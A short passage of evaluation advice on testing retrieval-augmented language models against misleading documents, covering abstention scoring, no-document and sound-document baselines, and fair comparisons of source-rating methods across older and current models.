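Evaluators should score abstention separately, distinguishing correct abstentions from incorrect ones. They should also test it with misleading documents, because missing evidence is easier to notice. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, small models that reliably abstained when the evidence was missing still answered up to 74% of the time when given a fluent false passage. In a check of 200 of the altered passages, 13% were faulty, so evaluators should also inspect a sample of the test documents by hand.

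The test should first record how accurately each model answers without documents and with sound ones. In *DRNOISE*, a false document lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy less than it lowered that of the other models, but only because Qwen3-32B had solved just 13% of the tasks to begin with. Zhou and colleagues avoid a related problem by counting a model as misled only on questions it had answered correctly from memory.

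Any method that uses ratings should have to outperform simply deleting the sources rated low by the same ratings, and a method that makes 20 calls should be compared with an alternative that also makes 20. The tests should also use current models. Except for the prompts, researchers tested all these methods on answering models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small. Such a method may not help a model like GPT-6 Sol, which already uses track records well, but it could greatly help one like Qwen3.8-27B, which ignores them.
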